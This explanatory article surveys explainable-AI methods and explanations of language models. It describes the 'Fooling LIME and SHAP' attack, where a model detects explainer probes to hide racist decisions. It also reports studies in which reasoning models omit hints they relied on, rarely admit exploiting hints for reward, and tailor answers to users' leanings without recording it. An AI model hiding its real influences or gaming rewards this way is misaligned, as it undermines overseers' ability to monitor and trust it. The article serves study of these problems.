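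The two methods agree here only because the formula is so simple. They differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the score equals the smaller of two inputs. The first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. The first is smaller all along the straight path, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole score, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. Both answers seem defensible, and the researchers call the preference for one of them "somewhat subjective".

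The original integrated gradients paper presents its straight path as the natural choice because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later researchers found counterexamples to some of the paper's claims that the method is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave corrected sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

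The choice of baseline causes more trouble in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero. A black image roughly fits, but then any black pixel in the photo gets a value of zero, even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised. A loan application has no obvious equivalent. A baseline of no income and no debt gives the refused applicant +0.60 for income and −0.30 for debt, but this baseline does contain a signal, because having no debt is a good record.

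One remedy is to average over many baselines, but this takes a lot of computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gets some of the benefit with less computation by picking baselines from points along the original path. Other methods change the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, and paths meant to pass only through realistic images, since a network may behave oddly on a half-darkened photo unlike anything in its training data.

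### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan may not care how the score divides between income and debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. For this applicant, the explanation would be "If your income had been £45,000, you would have got the loan."

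A program can find such a statement by searching for a changed application x′ that reaches the target score y′ and stays as close as possible to the real application x:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the loan's target score of 0.50, and the second is the distance between the two applications. The program keeps raising λ and repeating the search until the score is close enough to the target. This resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

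The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies between people, and then adding up the scaled changes. Suppose the deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. The applicant could reach 0.50 by earning £5,000 more, a distance of 0.5, or by paying off the £10,000 debt, a distance of 2.5. The program would report the income change. This distance also favours changing a few inputs over changing many slightly, which makes the explanation easier to use.

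Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest change is not always the easiest one. Someone with savings, for example, could pay off a debt sooner than they could get a raise. The method also doesn't model cause and effect. If a lender's model also used time in the current job, a person who changed jobs to earn more might lose as much from their shorter time in the job as they gained from the higher income.

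Counterfactuals can expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Their search for counterfactuals at first produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3, when the data recorded it only as 0 or 1. Once the researchers allowed only those two values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race is much weaker evidence that a decision didn't depend on it, because it describes only one of the ways to change the decision.

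Finding the smallest change that would alter a complex model's decision can be hard. Most methods use rules of thumb, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), so they may miss it. A single counterfactual can also be fragile, because a slight departure from it may reverse the decision. The applicant would get the loan with no debt, but a debt of £100 would give a score of 0.499, which is too low.

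Newer methods therefore look for a range of changes that would each alter the decision. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find a region in which every point changes the decision. For the loan, one such region combines any income from £45,000 to £50,000 with any debt up to £10,000. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, call such explanations interval counterfactuals and have tested them on users.

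A guaranteed range does not have to make the explanation more complicated. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports a method that found guaranteed regions for all 3,755 predictions tested. For neural networks, the median explanation changed one input and took less than a tenth of a second to find. These explanations generally changed no more inputs than those from popular methods that return a single point.

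### Which methods companies use

Some of the best evidence on the use of explanation methods comes from finance. In a survey of 118 firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of those that used AI also used at least one such method. Rankings of input importance were the most common, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%.

American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and FinRegLab found that those with complex models increasingly get the reasons from Shapley values. They tend to match the version to the model, using a SHAP method for models made of decision trees and integrated gradients for neural networks. Some now use Owen values, a relative of Shapley values that treats similar inputs as a group. Scored separately, ten measures of debt might each rank too low to be among the four or five reasons in the letter.

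*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that some institutions are also trying out language models that turn SHAP values into plain prose for staff. The prose is easier to read, but it comes from a second black-box model, so someone has to check it against the SHAP values.

European law may give counterfactuals a larger role. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judges said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*).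 For the refused borrower, "£45,000 would have been enough" comes closer to that kind of explanation than "income: −0.175".

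## Can these explanations be believed, or should simpler models be used instead?

Explanation methods return scores or pictures for any model, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is correct. Real black-box models have no short formula to check explanations against, so researchers test the methods indirectly. For example, they deliberately damage a model to see whether its explanations change.

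### Saliency maps of broken networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise images, so if a saliency map shows what the network has learned, it should change completely.

Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation also calculates slopes, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps still outlined the bird when every weight was random, and they looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

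Integrated gradients multiplies slopes by the input's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the photo show through regardless of the slopes. The bird stayed visible, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily have missed this.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet the explanations from integrated gradients still showed recognisable digits.

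*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues, however, that such results depend on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check by highlighting the right object. When a picture contains only one object, a good map can look much like an outline. The checks are therefore better at exposing a bad method on a particular task than at ranking methods in general.

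### A racist model that looked harmless

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP run through a model don't resemble real cases. Random changes to a defendant's record might produce a 19-year-old with 30 convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then built a model e out of two others:

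e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if it looks like an altered copy

For the COMPAS data from Florida, f used only race, labelling Black defendants high risk and everyone else low risk. The harmless model ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. The real defendants in the data therefore got racist decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measured ψ.

LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test. For one defendant, the score for race went from −0.42 to zero. SHAP was harder to fool: the attack moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and for only 67% when ψ used two made-up features. The version built to fool SHAP also reproduced the racist decisions for only 91% of defendants, making it less reliable than the version built to fool LIME.

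This attack requires a dishonest developer, so it gives little reason to doubt explanations from an honest bank. It matters for regulators who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. The attack fails if the detector can't recognise altered copies, so one defence is to make the copies more realistic. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) has proposed others. An auditor can also skip the explanations and compare the model's decisions on real records, where the racist model still discriminates.

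### When explanations disagree

Even when a model isn't built to mislead, different methods often give different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Almost all routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On photos, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But there was almost no correlation (0.001) between the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photo.

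Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME gives the refused loan applicant's income a positive number because earning more would help, but SHAP gives it a negative one if it compares the applicant with approved applicants, who earned more. Many users don't know what each number measures. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

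*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Why some explanations can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two properties often used to recommend SHAP and integrated gradients make them unreliable for some common questions. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the values assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's score and the average score. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

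Suppose two lenders each score people on income alone. At both, an applicant who earns £40,000 scores 0.40, and the average score is 0.30. Since income is the only input, completeness requires its value to be +0.10 in both cases. At the first lender, scores rise with income around £40,000, so a small raise would help the applicant. At the second, scores fall with income around £40,000, so a small raise would lower the applicant's score. The applicant can't tell from the +0.10 whether a raise would help.

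The general proof works the same way. The question is about cases close to the applicant, but the value also depends on baseline cases far away. A model's behaviour far away can be almost anything, so any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any value. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because the proof can use a model that ignores all inputs but one.

For any rule that uses these values to decide between two possible behaviours of a model, the theorem says that

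specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Both refer to the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem covers models flexible enough for an input's effect to vary across its range, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It describes the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on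 tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

These results don't make SHAP values wrong. A value of +0.175 for income is a correct share of the difference between two scores, but it doesn't show that earning more would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of misreading in a study of cancer trials. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

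### Asking narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. A lender can find out whether an extra £5,000 of income would get someone a loan by running the application again with the higher income. A tester can find out whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray by changing those pixels at random and watching the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, over 90% of the time, a reaction of more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this only works for narrow questions.

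Other defenders want to judge explanations by how well they do a stated job. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. If a model's inputs are independent, curves that show its average output at each value of an input can be the best possible additive summary of it. Correlations typical of tabular data lower R², the share of variation that a predictor accounts for, by only 1–2%. This supports using such curves for an overview of a model, but it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation for any one applicant.

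Explanations can also come with warnings. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP give a range for each score, which shows how far random sampling might have moved it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding a card with information about what an explanation can and can't show. The card is probably more useful than the range, since even a very precise score may not measure what the reader wants to know.

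The newest critics think the field has its priorities wrong. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences. It classified 77% as proposing new methods, but only 11% as including a user study and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. In the team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about three quarters called explanations at least moderately helpful, but 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Karimi (2026), in a different paper titled *Position*, blames the field's disputes on missing causal models, which describe what would happen if something changed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists 13 problems and calls for new lines of research.

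### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that if an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which.

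An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. Besides comparing error rates, the journalists fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that race affected them. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race. This criticism doesn't apply to the difference in error rates.

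Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it at once in a model they could read.

### Rules, points and curves

The simplest of Rudin's alternatives is a rule list. This one predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

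1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a police officer might write on a napkin, but a program called CORELS found it in the Florida data by minimising

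share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list of rules in under a minute, and Rudin reports that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object to it.

A scoring system adds up points instead. A program called RiskSLIM produced this one, which predicts arrest within three years of release:

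| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 points means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points. If one of those arrests is a clerical error, the correct risk is 50%. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire, needed to do this kind of calculation.

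Additive models are more flexible. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

With some simple models, a loan officer can read one number off a graph for the applicant's income and another off a graph for debt, then add them to get the score. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a leading example, learns these graphs from data. The hidden loan formula would need one more graph for its last term, which combines income and debt. A model with 200 graphs is hard to take in as a whole, but its explanation of each score is still exact.

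In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, who was on one of the teams, black boxes had no advantage on the data. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize.

### Many good models

Simple models can do so well because a dataset rarely has a single best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) studies the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model.

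*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why such sets are often large. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on luck and on events that no database records. This limits how accurate any model can be, and many different models can come close to the limit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying several very different kinds of model on the data as a quick test. If they all do about equally well, a simple model may too, which is a good reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

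The Rashomon effect also makes explanations less reliable. Suppose a bank records two nearly identical measures of debt. One good model may rely on the first measure and an equally good model on the second. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking of the inputs can flip, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Interpretable models only partly avoid this problem, because their rules may also change after retraining. Those rules show how a particular model decides, not necessarily what causes crime or default.

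### What simplicity costs in accuracy

On tables of meaningful data such as ages, incomes and test results, interpretable models usually perform almost as well as black boxes. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are interpretable, had a 91.9% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 91.7% for each of two leading black boxes. The EBMs led because of 16 artificial datasets, and the averages imply that the best black box was about 0.1 percentage points ahead on the 24 real ones. The paper's own, more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

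Other comparisons favour black boxes more clearly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box scored 91.7% on the same measure and an additive model scored 90.0%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes performed better by a limited margin. Simple models can also be harder to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

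Rudin replies that such contests miss part of the benefit of readable models, because people who can read a model also find mistakes in their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, but correcting the data after reading the models improved results significantly.

She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule that would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule suits the evidence better. The accuracy gap is small but varies from task to task, and a hospital or court can't judge whether it is worth accepting until someone has measured it.

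### Images and language

Rules and points don't work for photos or text, because a pixel or token means little by itself. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photo with training examples. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, a network matches the head, throat and feathers to typical sparrow parts, then adds up the similarities. Early versions were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers built them from. The comparisons determine the answer, but what counts as similar still depends on layers that nobody can interpret.

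Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were no known interpretable designs for large language models. Researchers have been trying to create some, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts their attempts by five design principles. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that interpretable models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

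The most ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. One of its developers is Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on saliency maps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. Just before its output, the model has to express its internal state in terms of concepts, so the score of each possible token splits exactly into three parts:

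score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the token "goal" scores 2.8. The model's breakdown of that score might be +2.1 from a football concept, +0.6 from concepts it learned without labels, and +0.1 from the remainder. Users can also turn a concept up or down and watch the text change.

Steerling's average benchmark results came within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for adding the concept layer stayed small and did not grow. This is encouraging, but Steerling has only about eight billion weights, and nobody has yet shown that these results hold for models as large as the leading chatbots.

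Steerling is also much less transparent than a points table. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept's label may be incomplete, for example if the "sports" concept also carries information about gender. The sum shows exactly how much the football concept added to "goal", but not why that concept was active. That depends on the earlier layers, which are as opaque as those of any other language model.

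## How can the answers of a large language model be explained?

None of the leading chatbots has a concept layer like Steerling's, so people have to explain the chatbots' answers after the fact. Methods designed for credit scores help only a little. SHAP can estimate how much each word of a prompt raised the probability of one output token, but an answer may contain 500 tokens, and each depends on all the tokens before it. Researchers therefore mostly read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, examine the computation inside the model, or search its training data for the answer's sources.

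### The model's written reasoning

Many chatbots write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. The steps can help because the model can build on what it has already written. But rewarding correct answers doesn't require the steps to include everything that affected the answer, even though they look like an explanation anyone can read.

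In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers significantly, but the written reasoning did not mention them, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that today's reasoning models, which came after the 2023 study, mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

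They still leave out a good deal. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a supposed answer key in the question's metadata. They then looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

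Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights. Across 10,276 changed answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. A second grading method raised the overall rate to 82.6% and one model's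 score from 68.3% to 98.9%. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was tested and graded.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended on the type of hint. They acknowledged supposedly stolen answers 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. Ordinary users are much more likely to state an opinion than to supply stolen answers, so models may be less likely to acknowledge the kinds of hints that matter most in ordinary use. Users who skip the reasoning also miss most of the acknowledgements. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

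### Influences that arrive through tools

The standard test puts the hint in the user's message, but AI agents also read emails, browsing histories and documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained signs of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. The researchers measured how often a model tailored its answer without recording the decision to do so:

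unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning leaves out the decision in 40% of those, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. On every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool. It was usually also higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

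Instructing models to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because models left out more when the preference was in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also had another AI model look for tailored answers. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73% of the time. Access to the answering model's reasoning added at most two percentage points, with no detectable improvement for preferences that came from tools.

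### When the steps do some work

An omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint. Planted hints are also a harsh test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead used ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave plausible arguments for "yes" both times. Rates of unfaithful reasoning reached 13% among commercial models, but were 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The low figures suggest that these two models rarely contradict themselves, but a model can leave out an influence without contradicting itself.

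Researchers can also interfere with a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. They delete steps, insert mistakes, or make the model answer early, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models to measure how often a written step was necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions.

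A model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer simply because the task is easy, as when the model recognises a hostile film review at once. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader can therefore put more weight on the steps of a hard calculation than on a chatbot's stated reasons for preferring one job applicant to another.

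To show that reasoning is faithful, a tester would need to change the factors it cites and check that the answer changes accordingly. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind. If the reasoning cites an applicant's debt as the decisive factor, lowering the debt should change the answer, but changing only the name should not. Another test is to make the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning and check whether the answer changes. These methods don't always agree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their standards of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks. Written reasoning covers almost everything a reasoning model does, but nobody yet has a general way to tell which parts to believe.

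### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A language model's answers may be hard to explain partly because the model can put only some of its internal state into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that language models have a limited set of internal representations available for reporting and flexible reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Their technique also revealed reasoning that didn't appear in the output. Researchers have to examine the computation itself to explain what the model can't report.

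An explanation of a model's answer can start with its neurons, the individual processing units in the network. For each token, a neuron produces a number called its activation, and it "fires" when that number is large. An explanation could list the neurons that fired if each one stood for a single concept, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

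The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three concepts. It can represent them as three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

- cats: (1, 0)
- cars: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poems: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for both cars and poems, so nobody can interpret that neuron on its own. The network can still distinguish the concepts as long as it seldom has to represent several of them at once.

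### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations x from the language model and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction d and strength f:

minimise ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every fᵢ ≥ 0 and every dᵢ of length 1

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second part penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few as possible, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

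In the small example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations (1, 0) exactly with a cat feature of strength 1. It could also use cats at strength 2, cars at 1 and poems at 1, because the cars and poems would cancel out the extra cat. The rebuilding error is zero both times, but the total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours using the cat feature alone. The penalty also weakens that feature slightly. With λ at 0.1, the sum of the error and the penalty is lowest when the cat feature has strength 0.95 instead of 1.

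After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels may look convincing without showing what the model has learned. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, common quality scores often couldn't distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. Similarly, some saliency maps still outlined a bird after the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones.

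John Hewitt of Columbia University questions the assumption that a direction stands for a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt describes one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another case, two directions each worked for one task on their own but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. A feature's label may therefore hold only for the strengths and combinations that someone has tried.

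### Following one answer through the model

A list of active features doesn't explain how they led to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic began to connect them in attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through the features that contributed to it. Its researchers first trained replacement layers that imitate the model's own layers but work through labelled features. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each feature contributed to a later one:

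contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, the feature contributes +2 to "Austin". The program removes the small contributions, and researchers group similar features by hand until they have a diagram a person can follow.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* includes an example in which a model is asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" in two steps rather than recalling a memorised answer. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, led to Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with California features inside the real model, which then answered "Sacramento". An intervention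 like this is needed to show that the original model works the same way, because the graph itself only describes the replacement layers.

The example is persuasive but unusually tidy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the short prompts its researchers had tried, and even those graphs were incomplete. A model can now work on a programming task for hours, and nobody has traced a model's computation through such a task from start to finish.

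### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix concepts at random. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argues that it is mostly wrong. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in the model's design and on weak tools. When the model was given ordinary design improvements but kept the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

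Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of unrelated functions developed through related steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

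Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. A person who has seen what makes a neuron fire can usually think of some connection, so a better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do next. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave these to another model, which could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, though it must be easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah.

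In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Facts were still spread across many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

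Even when individual neurons can be interpreted, an answer may still be hard to explain because so many neurons contribute to it. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. For the largest model, a 300-token answer would involve about 86 million activations, too many for a person to read even if each had a perfect label.

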